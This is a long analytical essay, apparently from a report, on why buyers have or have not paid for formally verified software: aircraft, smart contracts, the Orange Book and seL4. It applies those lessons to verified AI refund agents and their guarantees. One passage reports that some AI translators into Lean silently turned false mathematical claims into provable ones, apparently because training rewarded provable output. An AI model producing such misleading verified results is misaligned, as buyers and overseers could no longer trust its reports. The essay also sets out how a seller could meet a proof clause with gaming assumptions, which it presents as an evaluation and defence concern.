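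New projects began paying outside specialists to audit their code for weaknesses, and they published the reports. Some also paid for proofs. The Ethereum Foundation hired Runtime Verification to verify the contract through which people deposit the ether that secures the network. Nobody can change that contract now that it is in use, and an enormous amount of money depends on it. The proof covered the compiled code, and the work also exposed bugs in the compiler. In 2022 the token holders of Aave, a lending service, voted to pay Certora, another verification company, to write properties for Aave's code and keep checking them as the code changed.

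Of the five markets, this one gives ordinary customers the best reason to care, because depositors' own money is at risk. They can also read the audit reports before depositing. It is much less clear whether they prefer a contract with a proof to one with only an audit, and many presumably look at the interest rate first.

Audits don't guarantee much. Euler, another lending service, lost $197 million in March 2023 although several firms had audited its code. The attacker used a function that let people give away their collateral without checking that they could still cover their debts. Developers had added that function after most of the audits. A proof that every action leaves each account able to cover its debts would have failed at that function, if someone had written down the property and rerun the proof after the function was added. The attacker eventually returned most of the money.

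### What the money bought

The five markets have little in common except that buyers pay for proof. The last row of the table adds an agent that handles refunds for one shop.

| Market | Loss from one serious error | Who bears it | How stable the specification is | Copies | Does a regulator credit proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Hundreds of lives | Passengers, airline, manufacturer | Stable between software releases | Hundreds or thousands of aircraft | Yes, under DO-178C and DO-333 |
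| Driverless metros | Many lives | Passengers, operator | Stable for years | A few lines, with models reused | Recommended, but tests are enough |
| Processors | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Mostly the manufacturer | Very stable for arithmetic | Millions of chips | No |
| Cloud services | Many customers' private data | Customers and the provider | Very stable for cryptography, less so for access rules | One service with millions of users | Little or none |
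| Smart contracts | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Depositors | Differs for each project, and fixed only if the code is | Often one | No |
| Refund agent | Usually small | The shop | Changes with company policy | One set of rules, perhaps on a widely used gate | No |

Airbus mainly wanted a cheaper way to get a certificate it needed anyway. Avionics suppliers had similar motives. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) gives three reasons to use formal methods, with lower cost first and certification last. Intel stopped paying to simulate the part of the chip it had proved correct, and the teams Galois worked with often wanted faster releases. All of them also got more reliable products, but each could justify at least part of the cost against an existing budget. Dodds's manager, who had a huge number of compliance tests, would have bought for the same reason.

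Smart cards, the chips in bank cards and passports, are another example. The industry's security standards require a formal model of the security policy for a certificate at level EAL5+ or above. Lecomte, who worked on the first such certificates in France, writes that the manufacturers wanted that level mainly for marketing. The proof helped to sell the product through the certificate, which was what customers saw.

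Correctness mattered more to buyers at RATP and in smart contracts, who had seen tests or ordinary programming fail and would be harmed by the next failure. Still, acting on that experience took a particular kind of buyer. Lecomte calls the funding of the first B tool "a one-man decision", and Huisman and colleagues observe that many industrial successes depended on an individual academic who pushed for them. A market can start that way, but a seller can't count on finding such a person at every company.

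Even in these markets, proof has rarely been a purchasing criterion. Airbus, Intel and AWS used it to make products that customers bought for other reasons. Only RATP wrote it into a tender, and it later lost the right to do so. *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (Lecomte, 2020) still lists the lack of an "explicit requirement from the market" among the usual explanations for not using formal methods. The companies most likely to pay for a proof about an agent may therefore be those that build agents or gates, rather than the shops and offices that deploy them.

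### What agents have in common with these markets

Agents are most like smart contracts. Both move money by themselves, and strangers can attack them at any hour. An attacker who finds a weakness in either can use it many times before anyone notices. But an agent's losses are less final, because a company can usually correct a wrong refund or cancel a transfer if it acts in time.

The number of copies that one proof covers depends on what it proves. If a cloud company offers the same gate to all its customers, one proof serves everyone, as with a cryptographic library. But a proof about one shop's refund rules is useful only to that shop.

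Airbus had a large testing bill to reduce and a regulator who would accept proof in place of tests. Most companies that deploy agents have neither. No authority requires a shop to run thousands of tests on its refund agent, so a proof can't save it that cost. The closest equivalents to Airbus's testing bill are the cost of having people review an agent's actions and the cost of a supplier's time spent answering customers' security questionnaires. Regulators may also take a while to accept proofs about AI agents. The railway software standard EN 50716, which succeeded EN 50128, highly recommends formal methods at every safety level, according to MathWorks, which sells tools for meeting such standards. But a draft amendment to it, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), notes a lack of mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI.

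The biggest difference is in the specification. *Formal Methods at Scale* (Dodds, Launchbury and Magill) explains that cryptographic code is a good target because public documents specify it clearly, it is limited in size, its interfaces are clean, it rarely changes and its failures are serious. Division is at least as good a target, since everyone agrees on the right answer. A refund policy, by contrast, can change with every sale season, and two employees may disagree about what it means today.

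In the talk *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) argues that all the big successes in formal verification had specifications that were mathematically clean, stable and agreed by the system's users. Dodds ranks systems by how hard they are to specify, from cryptographic algorithms to general conversational AI, and finds industrial examples only at the two easiest levels. Even the PDF file format was too messy to specify successfully. Galois worked closely with the industry association to write a formal definition of the format and tested it on millions of cases. But the definition didn't match how real PDF readers behave, and it wasn't authoritative enough to establish that the readers were wrong. A formal version of a company's customer-service policy could easily have the same problem, because staff may make exceptions that the rules don't mention.

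Smart contracts are a partial exception. Many projects have their own business rules, which may change every few months, yet some still pay for proofs. They can afford to write a new specification each time because a single error may cost $100 million. An unstable specification doesn't rule out a sale, but it makes the proof more expensive to maintain. Suppose agreeing on a set of rules and writing them formally costs $20,000. That comes to $4,000 a year if the rules last five years, but $80,000 a year if the company rewrites them every quarter, even with an AI redoing the proofs for free.

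The proofs at AWS and Dassault, and RATP's own checks, were worthwhile because the same properties had to hold for each new version of the code, however often it changed. Agents also change constantly, as their makers switch models and rewrite instructions, so a property that stayed the same through these changes could be worth proving. LeanGuard's main theorem, for example, holds for every policy, so a company can change its refund window without changing the proof. Some business rules are nearly as durable. Few shops will ever want to refund more than the customer paid, whatever their return window. A vendor could write such a rule once and offer it to thousands of shops, but each shop would still need someone to connect it to the right prices and payment records.

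## Learning from markets where verified software did not sell

In the 1980s the US Defense Department tried to create a market for verified computer systems. It published a security standard whose top class required a mathematical proof, and it encouraged computer makers to expect customers. Honeywell made the first product to reach that class and sold fewer than 30 units.

### The Orange Book

People with different security clearances had begun to share computers, and the US Defense Department's experts believed that no commercial system could keep classified files from a determined user without clearance. At first the department paid contractors to build secure systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how its approach changed in the late 1970s. The government would write criteria, ordinary computer makers would build products to meet them, and a centre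 inside the National Security Agency (NSA) would rate the results. The criteria, published in August 1983, became known as the Orange Book. Lipner writes as an insider, having reviewed them before publication and later managed a project to meet them.

The table gives the main requirement of each class and adds up Lipner's yearly counts of completed evaluations. A product evaluated in several versions counts once for each version.

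| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or none | Not counted |
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with a log of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Labels for classified files, and rules that users can't waive | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
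| A1 | A proof, made with approved software, that the design follows the model | 4 |

Under the B1 rules, someone cleared for secret material can't open a top-secret file. A program with access to top-secret data also can't copy it into a file that people with lower clearance can read.

The A1 proof covered the design but not the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the running program might not follow the design. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) contrasts this with the view of Peter Neumann, a researcher at SRI, that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong. Early drafts of the criteria had a higher class, A2, for verified code, but nobody could yet verify programs of that size.

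The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" and expected vendors to start there and move up as customers wanted more. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* (1991) records that the government had suggested to industry that both agencies and businesses would buy secure products once they existed. By October 1990, one system held an A1 rating.

That system was Honeywell's SCOMP, a communications processor, and it never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company stopped the formal work. Because A1 differed from B3 mainly in requiring the vendor to prove its argument about the design, the estimate is unusually direct evidence of how much buyers valued the proof itself. The seller of a verified policy gate faces the same comparison when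 a rival offers a gate that is well tested but not verified.

### Digital's security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, built a security kernel that let several operating systems share one of its VAX computers without leaking classified data to each other. Work began in 1981, and a prototype was running by 1984. Full trials outside the company started in late 1989 and went well. The developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

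MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Lipner, the manager responsible, thought cancelling was better than "living with an unprofitable offering", although some colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Lipner has a decision to defend, but IBM seems to have reached a similar view of the market. It built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. Digital's engineering was good enough that Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) were still drawing lessons from it two decades later, in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

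### Late products and slow evaluations

By the time of the trials, the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. Digital planned to fix these problems but doubted that sales would repay the cost.

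Richard Smith (2013), who worked on LOCK, another A1 project, writes in *TCSEC* that its secure core took 211,000 hours of labour, including documentation and testing. At $1,000 for an eight-hour day, that labour would cost about $26 million. A vendor that sold only 30 copies would have to recover almost $900,000 from each. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA, which was paying, did not want to go through the process again.

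AI-written proofs would help most with these problems. A model can write much of the code and proof, and when the hardware changes it can redo the proof without another hundred person-years of work. The vendor would still have to spend time agreeing on the specification.

Evaluation added more years. Blacker, a set of network security devices, spent five years in evaluation before it got its A1 rating in 1991. The NSA's centre completed about five evaluations a year, often with staff who had little experience of complex systems. Vendors had often replaced a product by the time it received its rating.

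A proof checker could have done only some of the evaluators' work, because many disputes were about what the Orange Book meant. Evaluators and vendors argued about whether a channel between two programs was a "named object", and how far the logging rules applied to operators in the machine room. An online forum for these questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Easier proofs would not have settled these questions, and might have lengthened the queue by attracting more applicants.

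### Export licences

The US government reviewed every foreign sale of a system that was, or could be, rated B3 or above, partly because secure computers abroad would make American intelligence gathering harder. The National Academies review found that officials had granted every application in the previous three years, about 15 a year, but vendors still disliked the delay and uncertainty. Many earned half their revenue abroad. Multinational customers might also reject a product for their American offices if they couldn't use it everywhere else.

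A vendor that improved its product from B2 to B3 therefore made it harder to sell. Cheaper proofs don't remove a rule like this, and they bring more products under it.

### Buyers who waived the requirement

The government's own purchasing offices often ignored the Orange Book. The committee examined a small sample of 30 requests for bids from 1989, ten from defence organisations and twenty from civil agencies. Only 13 required compliance with official security standards, and five had no security requirements. Five of the defence requests cited the standards, but three of those didn't specify an Orange Book class.

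Buyers sometimes abandoned even written security requirements before making a purchase. Vendors objected that strict security rules limited competition, and an Air Force office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no available product met it. One industry source told MacKenzie and Pottinger that strong requirements would appear in requests for bids "and then they would be waived, watered down".

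Officials usually had a sensible reason to grant waivers, since the secure product cost more and was a generation behind. But the waivers kept sales low, which kept prices high. Optimists about verified agents can fairly say that cheap proofs would break this cycle, because officials have much less reason to waive a requirement that a cheap, up-to-date product can meet.

The history of C2 partly supports them. In 1987 a government committee ordered agencies to use C2 systems by 1992, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and unevaluated ones became hard for agencies to buy. C2 required no proof, and existing products could meet it. If proofs about agents become that easy to supply, an agency could demand them without losing its bidders. But someone would still have to order agencies to do so, as purchasing offices had not required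 C2 on their own. Vendors may also earn little from supplying proofs. The National Academies committee concluded that the first vendor with a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same from everyone.

Without such an order for the higher classes, supply alone achieved little. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, Meushaw and Simard recall that in 1999 the NSA's most senior advisory board warned of a serious and growing problem in protecting the government's most sensitive systems. Protection had declined for a decade, although the NSA's efforts had led to many high-assurance platforms.

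### A property that got in the way

The rule that A1 vendors proved also made their systems awkward to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*, a report of a talk by Lipner, explains that an official logged in at top secret who wanted to answer a secret email had to log out and back in at the lower level, or someone had to make an exception to the rule. This happened all the time. Too many exceptions undermined the guarantee, but people could hardly use the system without them.

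Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about unauthorised reading. The National Academies committee lists typical corporate security cases, including an employee who reduced certain customers' bills for a fee. The employee was allowed to change bills, so no access rule would have stopped the fraud. Security staff mostly wanted better logs and monitoring. A shop has the same problem when a false story leads its AI agent to pay a refund within the agent's limit.

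Smith concludes from LOCK that practical systems have many properties nobody can specify formally, and that developers who concentrate on the provable ones end up with an unusable system. When Smith's team built an email product on LOCK, a 90-day study found that testers caught far more flaws than the people working on formal assurance. If proofs took less work, a vendor could prove more properties, but customers would still have to say which ones they need.

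That email product, the Standard Mail Guard, passed messages between classified and less classified networks. It did find a buyer in the NSA, which adopted it "gleefully", in Smith's word, although the product never completed its A1 evaluation. The NSA had commissioned the work and accepted the argument for its security, so the agency didn't need a certificate.

### The top levels of Common Criteria

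Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book around 1999. It has seven assurance levels, and the highest, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. Smith's counts through 2006 show a huge group of products at EAL4, which requires no formal verification, and a "depressingly small number" above it. An EAL4 evaluation took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000.

Most buyers apparently didn't ask for any evaluation level. Smith estimates that only 3% to 6% of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated, though the figure for firewalls was nearer 20%. Some vendors made evaluation a regular part of their business, while many others tried it once and gave up. Smart-card makers were unusual in wanting a high level for marketing. These figures are old, but the scheme has since moved further from proof.

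Buyers had reason to be uninterested. Lipner reports that in the late 1990s, people who searched commercial products for vulnerabilities showed that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features. That leaves vendors no obvious way to get credit for a proof.

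### seL4 since 2009

The seL4 kernel's proof is much stronger than A1 required because it covers the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists uses in cars, aerospace, defence and secure communications. Its examples include the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot on board, and ONVO, a brand of the Chinese carmaker NIO. Many other uses are secret or unannounced, so outsiders can't tell how large the market is.

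Research budgets paid for the original seL4 proof, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work on the helicopter. CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* lists two Australian research bodies and four specialist companies as the foundation's first members, none of which makes a mainstream operating system.

The carmaker NIO is better evidence of commercial demand. It spent two years building its car software on the seL4 kernel, according to Brecknell's *NIO announces seL4-based SkyOS operating system*. As with Airbus, the manufacturer made the choice, and few drivers will know or care which kernel their car runs.

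General-purpose computers are a harder market because seL4 does little by itself. It divides memory and processor time between programs and controls which of them can communicate. A desktop or server also needs hardware drivers, a file system, network software and the applications people already use. In November 2025 Trustworthy Systems (2025), the research group behind seL4, released a firewall that runs on it. The group called the firewall a proof of concept with "very limited functionality" and hoped volunteers would help make it good enough for the group's own network.

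A company can get around this by running Linux in a sealed compartment on top of seL4. If an attacker takes over Linux, seL4 protects the other compartments. That is useful in a car, where the entertainment system must not affect the brakes, but much less useful on an office server, where nearly everything worth stealing is inside Linux.

The proofs have also lagged behind what customers need. Carmakers want critical and less critical software to share a processor, which requires a special configuration of the kernel. The correctness proof for that configuration, which the seL4 Foundation describes as "years in the making", is now finished for RISC-V processors. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, expected a proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors only by mid-2026.

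AI could shorten these delays and write many of the missing drivers. It may achieve more by verifying software that people already run, as Anthropic did with its 123 libraries, because nobody has to switch. Even in the Orange Book years, the best-selling security products were add-ons. IBM's RACF and two competing products added logins and audit records to mainframes that customers already owned. Most sales were to organisations that regulations required to have security controls. A policy gate is also an add-on, so it has a better chance than an agent that customers would have to adopt from scratch.

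### What Digital could have noticed

Some evidence of weak demand was available well before 1990. The 1987 order showed that the government was now pressing for C2. In December 1988, two of Digital's own staff, Gasser and Lipner (1988), reported in *Secure system development in industry* that C2 was the class required throughout a large manufacturer's customer base. By then, SCOMP had held its A1 rating for several years and had found few buyers.

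For someone selling verified agents, the most useful evidence comes from the National Academies committee's interviews, in which vendors said they often heard what security features customers would like but never heard a customer refuse to buy a product without them. A seller today can ask a prospective customer about the last bid it rejected for lacking evidence of verification. If there isn't one, the customer may want verification but be willing to buy without it.

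A sponsor that funds development may not pay for evaluation. The NSA funded LOCK's development but wasn't prepared to pay for the mail guard's A1 evaluation. *Lessons Learned* (Lipner, 2021), an abstract for a talk about fifty years of failed projects, lists "reliance on government claims about the market" as one of the common threads. Digital could have tested those claims in 1982, when it finished its feasibility study, by asking agencies to sign orders that depended on an A1 rating.

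## Making the proof readable and checkable for a purchaser

An agency that requires a proof as a condition of an order has to write down what the seller must prove, and later decide whether the seller has proved it. Both are hard for someone who can't read a formal specification, and that includes nearly everyone who buys software.

### Caveats that disappear

Dodds, writing for Galois, describes how a project can go wrong after delivering a thousand-line theorem and a proof that it holds. The client probably can't understand the theorem but is happy to hear that the software is verified. Three months later the client calls about a bug. Perhaps the proof didn't cover that code, the theorem allows the behaviour the client objects to, or the client changed something the proof relied on. Any of these explanations sounds like an excuse to the client. Dodds, himself an expert, has not read the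 formal model behind seL4's proof in detail, and guesses that most people who use seL4 haven't either.

For AWS's cryptographic library, Galois gave the client a page of caveats, 30 or 40 of them by Dodds's count. AWS publishes the list with the proofs. The May 2024 version names and defines 25 caveats. It also lists the processors and compiler settings the proofs cover, and the functions that need special treatment from the compiler. Many of these details matter only to specialists, but some determine whether the proof applies to a customer. For example, the proof for AES-GCM, a common encryption method, covers encryption only for data whose length is a multiple of 16 bytes, so it doesn't cover a 100-byte message encrypted in one call. A buyer has to know how its own software calls the library to notice this.

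Caveats also get lost as people pass them on. In Dodds's account, Galois gives the client's engineers technical results with technical caveats. The engineers simplify both for their managers, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the press office announces that there are "NO BUGS IN OUR SYSTEM". Each person gives a reasonable explanation to someone less technical, and nobody lies. A purchasing department is at the end of a similar chain, which runs from the seller's engineers through the seller's sales staff.

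Customers of libcrux, a cryptographic library, saw the effects in February 2026. Its maker had described the library as "formally verified" and offering "the highest level of assurance" (quoted in Symbolic Software, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, 2026). In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities that had escaped verification in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that had no proof, and one of those had caused real decryption failures in Signal. The maker replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, which Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes. Even if the maker is right, knowing that the fault was outside the proof doesn't help a customer whose messages can't be decrypted. In the maker's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes of the need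 to avoid oversimplifying for a larger audience and reports that the company has begun rewriting its documentation.

### A false claim with a valid proof

Language models increasingly write the specification as well as the proof, so a buyer needs to know how often the formal version matches what the customer meant. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example that needs only school mathematics. Someone claims that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. This is false, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, which gives 45. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned the claim into this:

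```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The mistake is the symbol ℕ, which restricts x to whole numbers. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no whole number x gives 5. In logic, an "if–then" statement counts as true when its condition can never hold, because there is no case in which it fails. The false claim therefore has a valid proof, which Lean will accept. Given the correct version, with 45, Kimina let x be any real number.

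A refund guarantee could have the same flaw. Suppose a seller proves that customers never get back more than the price of any order with the status "refund-protected". If the shop's database has no such status, the seller can prove this about any program, including one that pays every refund request twice.

To find out how common such errors are, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from worked solutions and had a language model introduce an error into each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. If it could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator had silently corrected the error. All four specialised translators did this often. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to hide errors, probably because its training rewarded statements that could be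 proved. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave an AI agent 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. People reviewed all 67 translations that passed Lean but not the judges, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted therefore had a different meaning from the original. Giving the agent access to Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it may change the statement's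 meaning.

Newer models do far better on this test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt at each statement and no tools, and a judge accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A further AI review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations the judge rejected. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. Still, a buyer should not assume that a 2026 model makes mistakes as often as a 2025 one.

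### Specifications of real programs

AI models asked to describe a company's software sometimes give a textbook design, even though no textbook covers that software. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can describe real systems in TLA+, the design language that AWS's engineers use. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's team, reports results for eleven systems. The evaluation first checks that a description compiles and runs. It then splits recordings of the real system into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after, and checks whether the description allows each step. Finally, it checks whether the description satisfies properties the system should always have. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with the real system and 41% on the required properties.

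One error involved ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers. When the servers elect a leader, each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's description kept every vote, a common pattern in textbooks, so it counted a server twice if that server changed its vote.

Coding agents that can explore a system's code do much better. According to the same article, Specula, a specialised agent the team is developing, gets full marks on the current tasks. That is good news for sellers, but somebody had already built the recordings and checks for the systems in those tasks. A refund policy has no recordings of correct behaviour unless the shop is willing to treat its past decisions as correct.

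*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to a purchase. AI agents read 581 programming-contest problems and wrote formal specifications of valid inputs and correct outputs for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, and the other two frontier models got 51% and 58%. Some specifications omitted conditions on the input, while others rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones.

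Accepting wrong answers is the most dangerous of these for a buyer. In the paper's example, a program must find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, that is position 1. A specification that only requires a 20 at the reported position would also accept position 3, so a program that returned 3 could come with a valid proof.

Asking an AI to check the specification helps only partly. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. Human review is no more reliable. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, judged whether sets of formal rules would keep a simulated player safe and let it finish a game. On average, they were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve the rules.

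A buyer could check specifications as Agarwal and colleagues did, by turning each one into a program and running it on specific cases. Many of their cases came from contestants' attempts to break each other's solutions. When the cases included only valid inputs and correct answers, GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 77% of problems. Adding invalid inputs and wrong answers reduced that to 58%. A buyer who tries only examples that should pass would therefore miss many bad specifications.

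### What the seller should hand over

A guarantee that a purchaser can use begins with a sentence in ordinary language. For the refund agent, it could be "No customer gets back more than they paid for an order, however many times they ask." Before seeing the formal specification, the buyer should add a few test cases of its own. For example, after refunding $60 on a $100 order, the agent may refund another $40 but must refuse another $60. The seller then runs the specification on these cases. If it caps each refund but not the total, it will allow the second $60, and the buyer will see the mistake without reading any Lean.

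AWS wrote its caveats for cryptographers. A purchaser needs assumptions written as things that somebody can keep true, with a name beside each.

| Assumption | Who keeps it true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The order record shows the price the customer actually paid | The shop | The record holds the list price, but the customer used a discount code |
| Nothing else issues refunds | The shop | An employee refunds a customer through the payment company's website |
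| The payment company carries out each approved refund once | The payment company | A connection fails, the system tries again, and the customer gets the money twice |

With this table, the shop's manager can see that staff must either stop making refunds by hand or record them where the program will count them. The client is less likely to make the angry call three months later, because they know which changes would break the guarantee.

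The proof also has to be about the software the buyer receives. Tolmach and Klaus warn that if Claude reads a program and describes it in Lean, the proof is about Claude's interpretation. The description might leave out what happens when a payment fails, and the proof would still be valid. They prefer a translator that applies fixed rules, because correcting one rule removes the same mistake everywhere. Someone still has to check the translator. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) found three kinds of gap between Rust code and the version that hax, one such translator, produces for proof. An easier check is to compare the two versions on random inputs, as Anthropic did for Python.

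Once the seller has made that connection, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified program, and the buyer's engineer can compare it with the installed copy's. If the agent runs only on the seller's servers, the buyer can't make this comparison and must either use an auditor with access to those servers or trust the seller.

Rerunning a proof can be fairly simple. AWS publishes its proofs with instructions for downloading them, building a container (a package with all the necessary tools) and starting the check. An engineer who knows nothing about cryptography could follow them. But a run can finish even if part of the proof is missing. Lean, for example, gives a warning but still processes a file that has the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should be. The buyer should ask for a report of every unproved step, which Lean can produce automatically.

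Updates can make all of this out of date. An agent's seller could rerun the proofs whenever the gate, the refund program or the rules change, as AWS does for its library. An urgent security fix that breaks the proof is more difficult, because the buyer must choose between a program with a known hole and one without a current guarantee. It would be better to settle this in the contract, for example by allowing the fix at once and giving the seller ten days to restore the proof.

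### A tender clause for the refund agent

A buyer might turn these requirements into the following clause:

> The supplier shall prove that the total refunded on any order never exceeds the price paid for it. The supplier shall list every assumption the proof relies on and deliver the exact version of the software that the proof covers. The buyer, or an expert it appoints, shall be able to rerun the proof check without the supplier's help. The supplier shall repeat the proof before any update to that software takes effect.

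A seller could satisfy every line with the faulty program that paid $60 twice, which compares each request only with the order's price. The seller lists one assumption, that each order receives at most one refund request. This excludes exactly the cases that matter, as restricting x to whole numbers did. Under that assumption the total can't exceed the price, so the proof is valid and the buyer's expert can rerun it successfully. If a customer then asks for $60 twice and gets $120, the seller can reply that the assumption was listed.

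Another seller might keep a proper running total of refunds but also give the agent a tool for issuing store credit as a goodwill gesture. A customer who paid $100 could then get a $60 refund and $60 in credit without the agent violating the clause, because the clause limits only refunds and store credit isn't a refund. The seller may not have planned this. Whoever wrote the specification may have looked only for tools with "refund" in their names.

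The buyer can close both gaps by changing two lines:

> 1. The supplier shall prove that the total value a customer receives back on any order, as money, credit or vouchers, never exceeds the price paid for it.
> 2. The proof may rely only on the assumptions in Annex A.

The buyer writes Annex A, which could contain just the three assumptions in the table. The buyer should also attach test cases, including some where the agent has to pay a refund, because an agent that refuses every refund would satisfy the clause. A seller could still find another gap, such as sending free replacement goods. Public buyers may face another problem, because procurement rules eventually stopped RATP from asking for proof or an equivalent method.

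### Who pays the certifier

A small shop won't write annexes or run containers. It would rather see a seal from a certifier that has done that work, and the seal's value depends on how the certifier makes its money.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged websites up to $7,999 a year. To find out how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up to sites with single-use email addresses and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Edelman discloses having sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

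Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy, or 5.4%. Among more than half a million sites without one, the figure was 2.5%. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

which means that good sites must be more likely than bad ones to have it. From Edelman's counts, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal. The pattern also held when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

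TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it earned a fee only when it issued a certificate. According to Edelman, it revoked two certificates in its first ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first.

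Both accounts could be accurate, because TRUSTe and Edelman were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules required sites to disclose how they used personal information, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Visitors took the seal as a sign of good behaviour in general, and bad sites had the most to gain from that misunderstanding.

BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, made applicants join a local Better Business Bureau and pass a more detailed review. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. It had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 privacy certificates before closing the programme to new applicants. Sellers have little reason to wait for a strict seal if buyers can't tell it from a lax one.

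A proof that anyone can check avoids part of this problem. The proof checker returns the same result no matter who pays, and any customer who runs it could expose a certifier that approved an invalid proof. No such check existed for TRUSTe's decisions, so Edelman needed data from automated visits to hundreds of thousands of sites to show that something was wrong.

The rest of the problem lies in the specification, because someone still has to judge whether "refund" should include store credit and whether assuming one request per order is reasonable. A certifier that approves weak specifications will attract more sellers than one that sends them back, just as TRUSTe had an incentive to accept most applicants. Its seal would also be harder to question, because the certifier could truthfully say that every product came with a valid mathematical proof. Buyers of any certified agent, including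 one with an AIUC-1 certificate, should therefore ask who paid for the assessment and who chose the property.

If the specification is short, buyers can afford the judgement themselves. At the earlier rate of 100 lines an hour, an expert could read LeanGuard's 583 lines of rules in about six hours, for less than $1,000. Reading the specifications behind the Signal proofs would cost about $32,500. A trade association could pay for that and share the opinion of an expert independent of the seller with all its members.

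Publishing the specification would also help, since the seller's rivals would have a reason to look for gaps. One of them could post the two $60 refunds as a counterexample that customers would understand. Similar outside scrutiny, made possible by public code, led libcrux's maker to rewrite its documentation. Sellers of business agents publish much less, though, and a company's refund rules may include fraud limits that it wants to keep from thieves. In that case, a certifier may be the only outsider who reads the specification.

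## Using insurance, liability and regulation to create demand

An insurer that covers an agent has a reason to read its specification, because the insurer pays for losses the specification fails to rule out. If it charged less to cover an agent with a good guarantee, even a buyer with no interest in correctness would save money by choosing that agent. Courts and legislators can also make a guarantee more valuable by making the buyer or the seller pay for losses that now fall on other people.

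### Raising the buyer's share of the loss

In the second invented break-even case, an agent makes ten errors a year that cost $50,000 each. A verified gate costs $40,000 a year and prevents 80% of the losses, while an ordinary tested gate costs $25,000 and prevents 76%. Each also blocks legitimate work worth $4,000. Suppose customers bear nine-tenths of the losses at first, and the law then makes the company bear more of them.

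| Company's share of the loss | Net gain from an ordinary gate | Net gain from a verified gate | What the proof adds |
|---|---|---|---|
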